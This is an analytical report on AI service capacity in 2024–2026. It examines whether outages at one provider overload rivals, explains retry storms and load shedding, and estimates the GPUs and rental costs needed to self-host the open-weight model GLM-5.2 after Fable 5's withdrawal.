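OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that Anthropic was short of chips but disagreed about whether it should have foreseen the shortage. OpenAI's criticism is partly fair, because Anthropic had signed fewer very large data-centre deals. But Epoch AI points out that revenue that more than triples in a quarter would grow about 80-fold in a year at the same pace. No sensible company would have bought chips for that in advance, and if growth had been fast but less extreme, the same caution would have looked like good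 management. A provider that will not hold spare chips for its own best case is even less likely to hold them for the users of a competitor's withdrawn model.

PiunikaWeb reported that OpenAI reset the usage limits for Codex, its rival to Claude Code, on every plan at about the time Anthropic explained its peak-hour limits. OpenAI may have been using capacity freed by departing users, but the reset is weak evidence of that. OpenAI said it wanted users to try some new plug-ins, it had an obvious interest in embarrassing a competitor, and the people who had deleted ChatGPT from their phones were a small part of its load. Claude's subscribers could also benefit from any freed capacity only by going back to OpenAI.

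## Outages of 2024 to 2026: does one service's failure overload the others?

Weeks of growth used up Anthropic's spare chips in the spring of 2026, but an outage can send users to other services within minutes. Outages are therefore a natural test of spillover, the extra traffic one service gets when another fails. When several AI services fail on the same morning, some users suspect spillover. On 3 September 2026, a user on X wondered whether people leaving Claude had overloaded ChatGPT. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet that quoted the post, found no verified evidence that they had.

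### What spillover would look like

Services can also fail together because of a fault at a supplier they share, or by chance. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Start | Errors | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | One service fails, then another does once people or software have switched | Slow answers, refused requests, "at capacity" messages | Strain eases when the first service returns or the other limits access |
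| Shared supplier | Both fail within minutes, in either order | The supplier's other customers have trouble too | Both recover after the supplier's repair |
| Coincidence | No consistent gap | Each service has its own fault | Each recovers on its own schedule |

Error messages are the weakest of these clues, because users see the same "overloaded" error whether a service ran out of capacity by losing half its chips or because its traffic doubled. The explanations can also combine, as when a supplier's fault takes down one service and its users then strain another.

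### 4 June 2024: ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity

ChatGPT was down from about 7:33am until 10:17am Pacific Time that Tuesday, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*. Claude and Perplexity, an AI search service, also failed that morning but were back by about 9:10am. A message on Perplexity's site attributed the failure to a surge in requests, as we would expect if ChatGPT's users had switched to it. Claude's site showed an error about rendering part of the page, which suggests a problem with web servers rather than chips, though a rush of visitors can overload web servers too.

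The recovery times fit spillover less well. Claude and Perplexity came back more than an hour before ChatGPT, when ChatGPT's users would still have been looking for a substitute. But the two services may have recovered by adding capacity or turning some visitors away, and Perplexity continued to have intermittent problems.

ChatGPT had also been down worldwide the night before, until about 12:21am Pacific Time, and Tech Newsday mentions no trouble at rival services then. But the rivals would have had more spare capacity because it was night in America, so we can infer little from this about what happened in the morning.

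A failure at a single cloud company is unlikely to explain the outages, because OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic mainly on Amazon's and Google's, and Google's Gemini mostly kept working. Perplexity's paying customers could choose models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a failure at either company could have broken part of Perplexity's service without any rush of new users. Spillover is plausible for Perplexity and possible for Claude. The outages' starting times would be the best evidence, but the report gives only ChatGPT's.

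### 10 June 2025: ChatGPT alone

The outage of June 2025 is a clearer test, because OpenAI published a cause unrelated to demand. OpenAI said that a routine operating-system update cut many GPU servers off from the network at 11:36pm Pacific Time on 9 June. At the outage's peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes had already suspected a cause other than excess load, because load problems usually ease within hours and ChatGPT had trouble for more than ten hours.

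The errors were worst from 2am to 8am Pacific Time, which is 10am to 4pm in London, so many Europeans lost ChatGPT in the middle of the working day. Many people at least looked for alternatives. Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025) reports that searches for DeepSeek rose 109%, to over 2.1 million, and searches for Claude rose 95%. Interest in Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot also increased.

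Searches are a poor measure of traffic, because people may search for DeepSeek only to read about it, and those who already have the app can open it without searching. Digital Watch describes users turning to rivals but reports no outage at any of them. The rivals therefore probably stayed up, though a short news item might not mention a mild slowdown.

This doesn't show that the rivals could have replaced ChatGPT, because only 35% of its requests failed at the worst point. Suppose ChatGPT had half of all traffic. If users had taken every failed request to a rival, the rivals' combined load would have risen by 35%. If they had taken one in ten, it would have risen by 3.5%, which might have gone unnoticed.

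A partial outage also gives users a good reason to stay. If each request fails 35% of the time, independently, two attempts in a row fail only 12% of the time, so retrying is easier than opening an account elsewhere. The rivals' lack of problems that morning is therefore better evidence that few people moved than that the rivals had much free capacity.

### 3 September 2026: Claude, Grok and ChatGPT

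This was the largest of the three overlaps. Grok is the chatbot of SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX. The times below are Eastern and come from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026), and Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (2026).

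| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:26am | Anthropic begins investigating errors on Claude |
| 9:30am | SpaceXAI reports trouble with Grok |
| 9:41am | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 10:43am | A routing error begins to block some users from ChatGPT and Codex |
| 10:45–11:15am | Complaints about Gemini rise, and outside monitors record failed API requests |
| 11:17am | OpenAI applies a fix |
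| 12:16pm | Claude's errors end |
| 12:55pm | OpenAI closes its incident |
| 1:07pm | Grok is fully back |

Ticong calculated that Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, counting ChatGPT as failing until Claude recovered at 12:16pm. But OpenAI fixed the routing error after 34 minutes. Xinhua reports a later period of increased errors but doesn't say how long it lasted. All three services may therefore have been in serious trouble together for little more than half an hour.

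A shared supplier best explains the Claude and Grok outages. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" (Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026). Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 in Memphis, and the two companies posted their notices four minutes apart. Anthropic's came first, but the order depends on how quickly each company's monitoring reacts.

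Claude's errors also fit a sudden loss of chips. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that users got the "529 Overloaded" message, which such a loss would produce. By the share rule, a fleet running at 80% of capacity reaches 100% if it loses a fifth of its chips but none of its users. The outage also began at 6:26am Pacific Time on a weekday, within the peak hours Anthropic had restricted in the spring.

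The API also failed, which is harder to explain because Anthropic planned to use the site for Pro and Max subscribers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). Anthropic may have moved subscribers to the chips that served the API, or may have been using Colossus 1 more widely by then. The company called the cause an "infrastructure issue" and, in the first reports, did not say whether it involved Memphis.

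ChatGPT's failure looks much less like spillover from Claude and Grok than its timing suggests. OpenAI blamed its own routing, and IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports that users got 404 ("not found") errors. A server short of capacity usually rejects requests because there are too many, or lets them time out. The fix also worked by 11:17am, while Claude and Grok were still down. If their users had overloaded ChatGPT, the extra traffic would still have been there.

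In March, ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times Claude's. Even if Claude's had since quadrupled while ChatGPT's stayed the same, every Claude app user moving at once would have added only about 7% to ChatGPT's audience. Coding agents could have shifted more load, because Claude Code uses far more computing than its number of users suggests, and Codex is an obvious substitute. Engineers also sometimes reroute traffic because load is rising, so spillover could have contributed indirectly to the routing error. Spillover might also have caused the later period of errors.

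Gemini is the most likely case of spillover that morning, though people mostly discussed ChatGPT. Gemini's trouble began about two minutes after ChatGPT's and ended about two minutes before OpenAI's fix. ChatGPT has so many users that a small fraction of them could strain another service, and Ticong cites reports that Gemini was slow as well as failing, which is typical of overload. But two minutes is very little time for people to give up on one service and open another, so software would have had to do much of the switching. Google also listed no incident, and people sometimes report the wrong service when several are failing. If there was spillover to Gemini, it was mild and lasted half an hour.

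No shared supplier seems to have failed. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds reported no downtime, and the network company Cloudflare said it was operating normally. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* adds that a dependency might not appear on public status pages. Shared dependencies have caused joint failures before. In June 2025 a faulty update at Google Cloud also took down several Cloudflare services, because Cloudflare stored data there, and in October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud disrupted ChatGPT, Slack and Snapchat, as Tauschek recounts.

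### How often outages overlap by chance

Small incidents at different companies often overlap. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026) counted 282.2 hours of incidents at Anthropic and 80.2 at OpenAI, or 42% and 12% of the month. If these were independent, both companies would have had an open incident 5% of the time, or about 34 hours. The same calculation for January, using IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026), gives about five hours. These are overestimates if a company's own incidents overlapped, because the totals would then count some hours twice. Even so, simultaneous incidents on two status pages are not evidence of a connection.

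Serious outages are rarer. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that over the 90 days to early September, ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time (about 8 hours of downtime) and Claude's website 99.4% (about 13 hours). If their outages were independent, both would be down at once for about three minutes in 90 days. If a typical outage lasts two hours at ChatGPT and three at Claude, outages at the two would overlap about once in six years.

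That figure assumes that outages are equally likely at any hour. But traffic usually peaks on working days, when engineers also make most of their system changes. All three mornings examined here were weekdays. If every outage fell within the same 50 working hours of the week, ChatGPT and Claude outages would overlap about once in two years. Four large services make six pairs, so if all four were about equally unreliable, outages would overlap in some pair about every four months.

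Two large services can therefore fail on the same morning by chance now and then. Three independent failures are far less likely, but on 3 September a fault in Memphis could have caused both the Claude and Grok outages. Only the timing of ChatGPT's routing error would then be a coincidence.

### How overload spreads

Spillover is still possible. Engineers understand how a moderate surge can bring down a service, and most of the mechanisms involve software that reacts to a failure by sending more requests.

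When a request fails, a program usually tries again. Suppose a service has a capacity of 1 and demand of $D$, and programs make up to three attempts at each request. If a fraction $f$ of attempts fails, the total number of attempts is

$$A = D\,(1 + f + f^2)$$

If the service completes as many requests as it can and refusing the rest uses no capacity, then $f = 1 - 1/A$. When demand is 10% above capacity, the solution is $A \approx 1.82$, so retries raise the excess from 10% to 82%. Even so, about 91% of requests eventually succeed, and the extra attempts subside once demand drops below capacity.

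Overload is worse when failed requests still use up capacity. If a queue is long, a program may stop waiting and resend its request, but the service still processes the original, whose result goes unused. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives an example of a system that can handle 300 requests per second and normally receives 280. A brief surge slows it down until every request times out, and each program then sends a second copy. The system now receives 560 requests per second and stays overloaded after the surge has ended.

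Engineers call this a metastable failure, because the overload keeps itself going. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) simulated a single server whose queue was still full 600 seconds after the load had fallen, and which was doing almost no useful work. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) reproduces the same loop in a model of clients and a server. A study of 22 real metastable failures at 11 organisations, summarised in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, found that retries sustained more than half of them. AI services are exposed to such failures because their requests take a lot of computation, especially those from coding agents with long contexts.

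Retries multiply across layers of software. If an app, a gateway and a cloud service each make three attempts, one failing request can become 27. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) examined retry code in 200 open-source Python projects, then simulated the policies with 100 trials for each configuration. In the simulations, standard retries cut the success rate by a quarter when many components failed together.

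However, most surges of retries subside. On 12 February 2026, a faulty update made some of OpenAI's server clusters reject requests, and successful ChatGPT requests fell by about 35% at the worst point. According to a write-up by OpenAI (2026), retries temporarily increased traffic, but the service recovered fully within 20 minutes.

Retries usually go to the service that failed. Its traffic reaches a rival when people switch services or when gateways such as LiteLLM, Portkey and OpenRouter, which can redirect developers' requests to another company's model, do so. People switch one at a time over minutes or hours, but a gateway can redirect all its customers' requests at nearly the same moment. Suppose a failed provider had three times the traffic of its main substitute. If gateways redirect 5% of that traffic to the substitute, its load rises by 15%, enough to take it from 80% utilisation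 to 92% before anyone could add chips.

Switching also fails in less visible ways. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes how gateways treat each request separately, so if the failed provider held the conversation's history, the substitute gets one message without its context. A user who gets a useless answer will probably ask again, which adds to the load. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several AI providers, lists chains of retry storms caused by naive switching. According to the catalogue, the most dangerous failures are often silent, with a corrupted answer returned under a success code.

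Automatic switching is still limited, which may be one reason the outages so far have caused little clear spillover. Ticong notes that an application built on one company's API switches to another only if its developers have prepared for it, and that coding tools may stay down until engineers reroute them. Automatic switching could spread quickly. After 3 September, a Forrester analyst quoted by ITPro advised companies to adopt several models and prepare fallbacks. This is sound advice for each company, but the companies that follow it will all rely on the same spare capacity, and the next outage will send more traffic to the substitutes in its first minute.

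### Refusing, spacing and ranking requests

A service can protect itself by refusing excess requests early, which engineers call load shedding. It has to refuse them before the chips start work, so that refusals use almost no computing capacity. In the example of 300 requests per second, a server that accepted only what it could finish in time would keep completing about 300 per second instead of working on requests that no one was still waiting for. Some users would get an immediate error, but the rest would get normal service.

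The programs that send requests also have to limit and spread out their retries. A program can wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, so that thousands of programs don't all retry at once. It can also keep a retry budget, which limits retries to a share of its normal traffic. With a budget of 10%, 100 original requests can become at most 110, whatever the failure rate. In the simulations in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, budgets that adapted to the state of the service kept the success rate at its baseline. A program can also use a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests for a while after repeated failures.

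When there isn't enough capacity for everyone, a provider can rank requests, for example by serving paying customers before free users and live conversations before overnight jobs. Tauschek observes that one failed request in a long agent task may involve minutes of work and half-finished changes, and recommends saving progress so that the job can resume without repeating finished steps. This also reduces the load on the substitute.

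These protections can block traffic they should allow. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI's system for enforcing limits on Codex lost contact with a service it needed and began rejecting legitimate requests as if customers had sent too many (OpenAI, 2026). On 23 July, a supplier's network failed. After the first recovery at 11:16am Pacific Time, its automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks disrupted traffic again, and the problems lasted until 2:26pm (OpenAI, 2026). A rush of displaced users could trigger the same kind of defence, since thousands of new connections within minutes can look like an attack.

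### A traffic shift inside OpenAI

At about 4:39pm Pacific Time on 14 July 2026, a change to OpenAI's web routing overloaded part of its service by concentrating requests on a small part of the available capacity, according to OpenAI (2026). Requests failed or timed out, and affected users could not load ChatGPT, start a session or sign in. Engineers undid the change at 5:18pm, and the service recovered within about a minute.

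This is a documented case of redirected traffic overwhelming servers that had been working normally, as spillover between companies would. Total demand had not risen and the rest of the fleet still had room, but that spare capacity did not help the servers that received the extra requests. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop the shift. The company said it would limit how much traffic a staged change can move at once and improve its monitoring of unexpected shifts.

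The quick recovery suggests that no retry storm took hold. It also depended on OpenAI controlling both the source and the destination of the traffic, so its engineers could send the traffic back. A rival that receives a failed provider's users can't do that. The write-up does not specify whether the overloaded capacity was web servers or accelerators, but the sign-in failures suggest that web servers were at least part of it.

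### What 156 incidents at Microsoft show

Status pages rarely show how often a service is short of capacity. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) instead uses Microsoft's internal records to analyse all 156 high-severity incidents (an average of 1.7 a day) on one of the company's platforms for running AI models from April to June 2025. Five engineers classified about 31 incidents each, assigning every incident to one of four causes. To check the labels, the team classified 31 incidents a second time, and about 90% received the same label.

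Failures of the software that runs the models caused about 60% of the incidents. Of these failures, 40% were timeouts and 29% were due to exhausted resources. Exhausted resources therefore account for about 27 incidents, or 17% of the total, although overload probably caused some of the timeouts too. Infrastructure faults, such as broken servers and wrong settings, caused another 20%. An earlier Microsoft study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), found that infrastructure was the primary cause, so the split may depend on the platform and on how researchers define the categories.

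| Action that resolved the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None, or monitoring only | 75 | 48% |
| Urgent change to code or settings | 44 | 28% |
| More capacity | 15 | 10% |
| Restarting machines and moving their work | 14 | 9% |
| Sending traffic elsewhere | 7 | 4% |
| Deleting a deployment | 1 | 1% |

Staff added capacity by hand in all 15 cases. Sending traffic elsewhere was partly automatic, and Ranganathan and colleagues recommend automating it further because it shortens incidents. In one example, moving requests to another region or endpoint (the address through which customers reach a model) raised the share that succeeded. But they found that the number of spare GPUs limited how much moving work off bad machines could help. In about 96% of incidents only one endpoint was affected, so the rest of the platform was usually available to take the traffic, which would not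 be the case if a whole provider were lost.

The study also describes a capacity crisis in which bursts of traffic overwhelmed models that process images and models that reason at length. The team limited the number of tokens waiting at the load balancer, the component that distributes requests, and throttled individual customers. It also made programs wait longer between retries and changed the number of GPUs and processors. Availability stabilised, and fewer requests timed out. Because the team combined these changes, the outcome doesn't show how much each contributed.

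Token output on Microsoft's platform grew 27% between April and June, and the 75th-percentile wait for the first token rose from 0.21 to 0.27 seconds. By the share rule, losing a provider with 21% of the market would also increase the remaining providers' traffic by 27%, but in a day instead of two months. Microsoft's platform had time to adjust, so its small slowdown doesn't show how services would handle a sudden loss.

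These results come from one company, and the researchers assigned each incident a single cause and a single effective action. They excluded less serious incidents, which would include many mild slowdowns. The study did not examine whether any surge came from a rival's outage. But it shows that a large AI platform has serious incidents every day from internal causes, so anyone who looks for a failure on the day of a rival's outage will often find one.

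### Why many users wait

An outage of a few hours displaces much less work than a withdrawal of the same service. Someone who expects ChatGPT back by lunchtime can do something else until then, and a company will seldom move its software to a new model for a morning. Much of the postponed work then returns to the provider that failed. After a withdrawal, users can't return to the service, so the work goes to a rival, an older model or no service at all.

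In one respect, an outage is harder on rivals than a planned withdrawal would be, because it comes without warning and leaves them no time to add chips or change limits. A planned withdrawal could shift users to other services over weeks, and even the surge before Claude's outage of 2 March 2026 built up over several days. The withdrawal of Fable 5 was nearly as sudden as an outage, but Anthropic's older models remained available.

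An outage can also leave the same model available by another route. TechRound reported that when Claude had problems in early June 2026, Anthropic said customers who used it through Google's or Amazon's cloud had no trouble. Those customers didn't need a substitute, so they added no load to Anthropic's rivals. When the government ordered Fable 5 withdrawn later that month, Amazon ended access through its cloud too.

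## Open-weight substitutes in 2026: GLM and the market for rented GPUs

Users who lose a model such as Fable 5 can host an open-weight model on GPUs they own or rent. In June 2026 the strongest candidate was GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). But GPUs were scarce that spring, and Z.ai itself had been short of chips since January.

### Z.ai's shortage

Z.ai ran short of computing capacity after releasing GLM-4.7. The model attracted so many users that from 23 January the company accepted only 20% of its usual daily number of new subscriptions to the GLM Coding Plan, its service for programmers, according to Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars* (2026). Existing subscriptions renewed as normal. US sanctions restricted Z.ai's access to Nvidia's best chips, so it could not easily add capacity. On 12 February it raised the plan's price by at least 30% for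 new subscribers, as Li and Cash reported for Reuters. AlgeriaTech (2026) describes a second increase of 8–17% on 8 April for the newer GLM-5.1.

Neither the quota nor the February increase applied to existing subscribers. People who have just lost another company's model are new customers, so this kind of rationing affects mainly them. Developers could presumably still pay Z.ai by the token, since the reported quota covered only the Coding Plan.

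Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to Coding Plan subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order against Fable 5, and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Both release dates in *Quantitative Analysis* are therefore correct. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) says the company opened the Coding Plan to all users in August, so sign-ups were probably still restricted in June, when Fable 5's users were looking for a replacement.

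The announcement also shows how much a company can expand while it rations. By the end of August, Z.ai's platform was handling more than 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year, although the average API price had doubled. The cost of serving each token fell by 80% over the first half of the year. These figures imply that the growth in tokens came from about an eightfold rise in total serving costs and a fivefold gain in efficiency. Z.ai was by then running models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* cites an estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip has about 60% of an H100's performance for inference. If Z.ai's chips were similar, together they could do the work of about 60,000 H100s.

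In August Z.ai tested a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under a false name on OpenRouter and another platform for developers. It handled more than 62 trillion tokens in six days, or about 10 trillion a day. It uses 18 billion parameters for each token, compared with 40 billion for GLM-5.2, so the traffic put less than half the load on the chips that it would have with the larger model. Even so, Z.ai went from turning away four in five new subscribers in January to having a great deal of capacity seven months later, though that is too long a wait for users who lose a model overnight.

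### Nine hosts within a day

Z.ai's quotas did not limit the supply of GLM-5.2 for long, because the model's MIT licence lets anyone run it, including for profit. On 17 June, the day after the weights came out, Willison found nine providers offering it on OpenRouter. Almost all charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens.

The large cloud companies took nine to fifteen days to offer DeepSeek's R1. GLM-5.2's hosts were probably faster because GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 are about the same size, so a company that already served them could load the new weights onto the same machines. GLM's OpenRouter traffic rose nearly tenfold that day, yet the hosts' prices were almost identical. A host with no spare GPUs would have had reason to charge more, but providers seldom change prices within a day, so this is only weak evidence of spare capacity.

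Users who moved to GLM-5.2 gave up some quality. The model accepts only text, so it can't read a screenshot or a scanned document. On AA-Briefcase, a test built from long office projects, Tom's Hardware lists Elo ratings of 1,587 for Fable 5, 1,356 for Opus 4.8 and 1,266 for GLM-5.2. These ratings imply that Opus 4.8 would win about 63% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, and Fable 5 would win about 86%.

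Most displaced users would have found it much easier to pay one of the nine hosts than to self-host. A company might still prefer its own cluster if it can't send its data to an unfamiliar host, or if it wants capacity that other displaced users can't fill.

### Fitting the model into memory

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters. At 16-bit precision each takes two bytes, so the model occupies 1.51 terabytes. GPUs usually come in servers of eight, and the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory per chip, so a server has 1,128 gigabytes. Storing the parameters at lower precision makes the model smaller, sometimes at a small cost in quality:

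| Precision | Size of GLM-5.2 | Memory left on eight H100s | Memory left on eight H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1,506 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 8 bits | 753 GB | Does not fit | 375 GB |
| 4 bits | 377 GB | 263 GB | 751 GB |

The smallest practical installation is therefore one H200 server at 8 bits, or one H100 server at 4 bits. The remaining memory has to hold the key–value cache for every request in progress. GLM-5.2 accepts up to a million tokens of context, but Tom's Hardware notes that throughput drops sharply beyond tens of thousands. So even a server that holds the model with room to spare may serve only a few long coding sessions at once.

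### How many GPUs a company would need

The number of GPUs needed depends heavily on how quickly each user must get an answer, because larger batches raise total output but slow each answer.

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) measured this trade-off for GLM-5 on Nvidia chips. Each GPU handled about 5,900 tokens per second when each user received about 25 tokens per second, and about 200 when each user received 260. These totals probably include prompt tokens, as SemiAnalysis' other totals do, and the higher speed matches a test in which prompts and answers were each about 1,000 tokens long. Output was therefore probably about half of each total, or 2,950 and 100 tokens per second.

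Suppose a company's staff and software had been producing a billion output tokens a day with the withdrawn model, which is an average of 11,600 per second. If its load varies as much as that of the Azure code service described earlier, the peak is three times the average. If GLM-5.2 also needs 1.2 times as many tokens per task, the cluster must produce about 41,700 tokens per second at peak. At 85% utilisation, the sizing formula gives these numbers:

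| Serving conditions | Output tokens per second per GPU | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, 25 tokens per second for each user | 2,950 | 17 |
| DeepSeek model on a large H200 cluster, no speed target | 2,200 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 on ten H100s, as Du and colleagues assume | 140 | 350 |
| GLM-5, 260 tokens per second for each user | 100 | 490 |

The second row uses a benchmark by vLLM (2025), the team behind a widely used free program for serving models, and treats all of the benchmark's tokens as output. The benchmark ran DeepSeek's model, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, close to GLM-5.2's 40 billion. But it spread the model over several servers with fast links between them, and a company with three servers and little experience should expect less. The third row is a more cautious estimate of what such a company might achieve at first.

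In the GLM-5 benchmark, a tenfold increase in speed requires about thirty times as many GPUs. Most people read more slowly than 25 tokens per second, so a chat service loses little at that speed. Slow output matters more for coding agents, because a task that takes 43,000 output tokens lasts 29 minutes at 25 tokens per second and under three minutes at 260. Still, a company that had lost its model could start at the slower speed on two or three servers and speed up when GPUs became easier to find.

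Long prompts can change the result just as much. In another test, prompts had 8,000 tokens, answers had 1,000, and each user received 154 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis measured about 240 input and output tokens per second per GPU, of which only about 27 would have been output. At that rate, the example needs about 1,840 GPUs. Agents' prompts are even longer. The median was 140,000 tokens in traces of Claude Code and Codex, but a cache could in theory hold 99.2% of a typical prompt. A self-hosted cluster for coding therefore needs enough storage for its caches.

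### Tokens per task

The factor of 1.2 in the example is an assumption, and the real ratio depends on which model the substitute replaces. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, counts the output tokens that models use per task on its Intelligence Index. The table uses the company's figures as Willison quotes them, and the last column gives the ratio $r$ if GLM-5.2 replaced each of the other models.

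| Model | Output tokens per task | Index score | $r$ if GLM-5.2 replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 43,000 | 51 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37,000 | 44 | 1.16 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35,000 | 43 | 1.23 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26,000 | not given | 1.65 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 24,000 | 44 | 1.79 |

GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 are similar in size, so a host that upgraded would have needed about 65% more GPUs for the same tasks, if throughput per GPU stayed the same. GLM-5.2 uses much of the extra computing to reason for longer. MiniMax-M3 matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's score with about a third fewer tokens, so the strongest available model isn't always the best choice when GPUs are scarce.

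Fable 5, by contrast, may have used more tokens than GLM-5.2. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 cost an average of $31 per task, about 13 times GLM-5.2's $2.40. Its list price was about 7 times GLM-5.2's for input and 11 times for output. With equal token use, the cost ratio would have been between 7 and 11, so Fable 5 probably used more tokens, although different discounts for cached prompts could also explain the gap. This suggests that GLM-5.2 would not have needed more tokens than Fable 5 on long office tasks, but its results were worse, and users might have had to repeat some of the work.

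### Fable 5's traffic as a scale check

Fable 5's early traffic on OpenRouter was reportedly 205 billion tokens a day. OpenRouter's weekly totals are consistent with this figure but do not confirm it. Anthropic's models together averaged about 850 billion tokens a day in the week of the launch, so Fable 5 would have accounted for about a quarter of that on the days it was available.

DeepSeek's service handled about 0.43 billion tokens per GPU per day in February 2025. At that rate, 205 billion tokens a day would occupy roughly 480 GPUs on average. A fixed fleet large enough for peak traffic of 1.7 times the average would need about 810. Renting 480 H100s at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour would have cost about $27,000 a day.

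The true number for Fable 5 could be very different. Anthropic has not published the model's size, but its high price suggests that each token took more computing than DeepSeek's did. If it took three times as much, the average would be about 1,430 GPUs. Two factors could lower the number: newer GPUs are faster than the H800s DeepSeek used, and a cache can cover much more of the input for coding agents than it did for DeepSeek's service.

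The estimate is more accurate for GLM-5.2, which uses only slightly more parameters per token than DeepSeek's models. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) puts GLM-5.2's traffic on OpenRouter at about 570 billion tokens a day that summer, which would take about 1,330 GPUs at DeepSeek's rate per GPU. GLM-5.2's hosts were serving nearly three times the tokens reported for Fable 5. They could have replaced Fable 5 for OpenRouter's developers, but those developers were only a small part of Anthropic's business.

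### Renting GPUs in the spring of 2026

A few hundred GPUs is a small number in an industry with millions, but in early 2026 almost none were free. In October 2025, a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 per GPU-hour, according to SemiAnalysis. By March 2026 it cost $2.35, an increase of 38%. Renting on demand, without a long contract, had become impossible. The monthly history on the page of SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the change for the H100:

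| Month | Composite index | On-demand price | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | Sold out | $1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | not given | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

The composite index, which combines prices from many sellers, hardly moved in February while the chips disappeared from the market. Providers of on-demand GPUs usually keep their prices fixed for long periods, so a shortage reduces the number of available GPUs before it raises prices.

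SemiAnalysis, which helps customers find GPUs, reported that they had become hard to rent. Half of the providers it asked for a cluster of 64 H100s or H200s had sold out completely. Some large providers no longer rented out single servers. Customers on Amazon's cloud were competing to pay $14 an hour for each B200, a newer Nvidia chip, on terms that let Amazon take the chip back. AI companies were renewing their contracts for older chips, which kept most of them off the market. Customers had also booked all the new capacity due to start before August or September.

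A company that decided on 13 June to replace Fable 5 with its own cluster would therefore probably have found very few GPUs to rent. The 480 GPUs in the scale check equal seven or eight 64-GPU clusters, and half the providers could not supply even one. A company that already had GPUs was much better placed because it could move some of them from less urgent work.

Price was a smaller obstacle. The B200's composite price was $3.68 per GPU-hour, so three eight-GPU servers would have cost about $2,100 a day. That would have been enough to serve the billion-token company at 25 tokens per second, if the company matched the benchmark. Buying the same output from a GLM-5.2 host would have cost about $5,300 a day, plus the charge for input. But the 490 GPUs needed at 260 tokens per second would have cost about $43,000 a day.

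### October to December 2026

Prices were higher in the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported in mid-October that an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Neither is directly comparable with the one-year contract price in March. The trend is clearer for the B200. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites figures from the data company Silicon Data showing that the chip's spot price rose 28% from May to November, while prices for 12-month contracts rose 22% and those for 24-month contracts rose 14%. The larger increase for short rentals suggests that customers wanted chips immediately and expected the shortage to ease.

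By late November the market for rented GPUs seemed to be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. A few days later, the same publication's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who thought some AI startups had committed to more servers than they needed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reported that Anthropic was returning chips to SpaceX, which had cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell generation by nearly 30%. Parekh also expected new restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips to free some capacity for American companies.

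These reports are consistent with Silicon Data's figures, because prices can fall for several weeks and still be higher than in May, and the reports of unsold servers cover only the latest part of the period. A company looking for a few servers in early December 2026 probably had a much better chance of finding them than one looking in March, though no count of free GPUs confirms this. The surplus servers startups were offering were especially useful for an emergency because they were already installed and powered.

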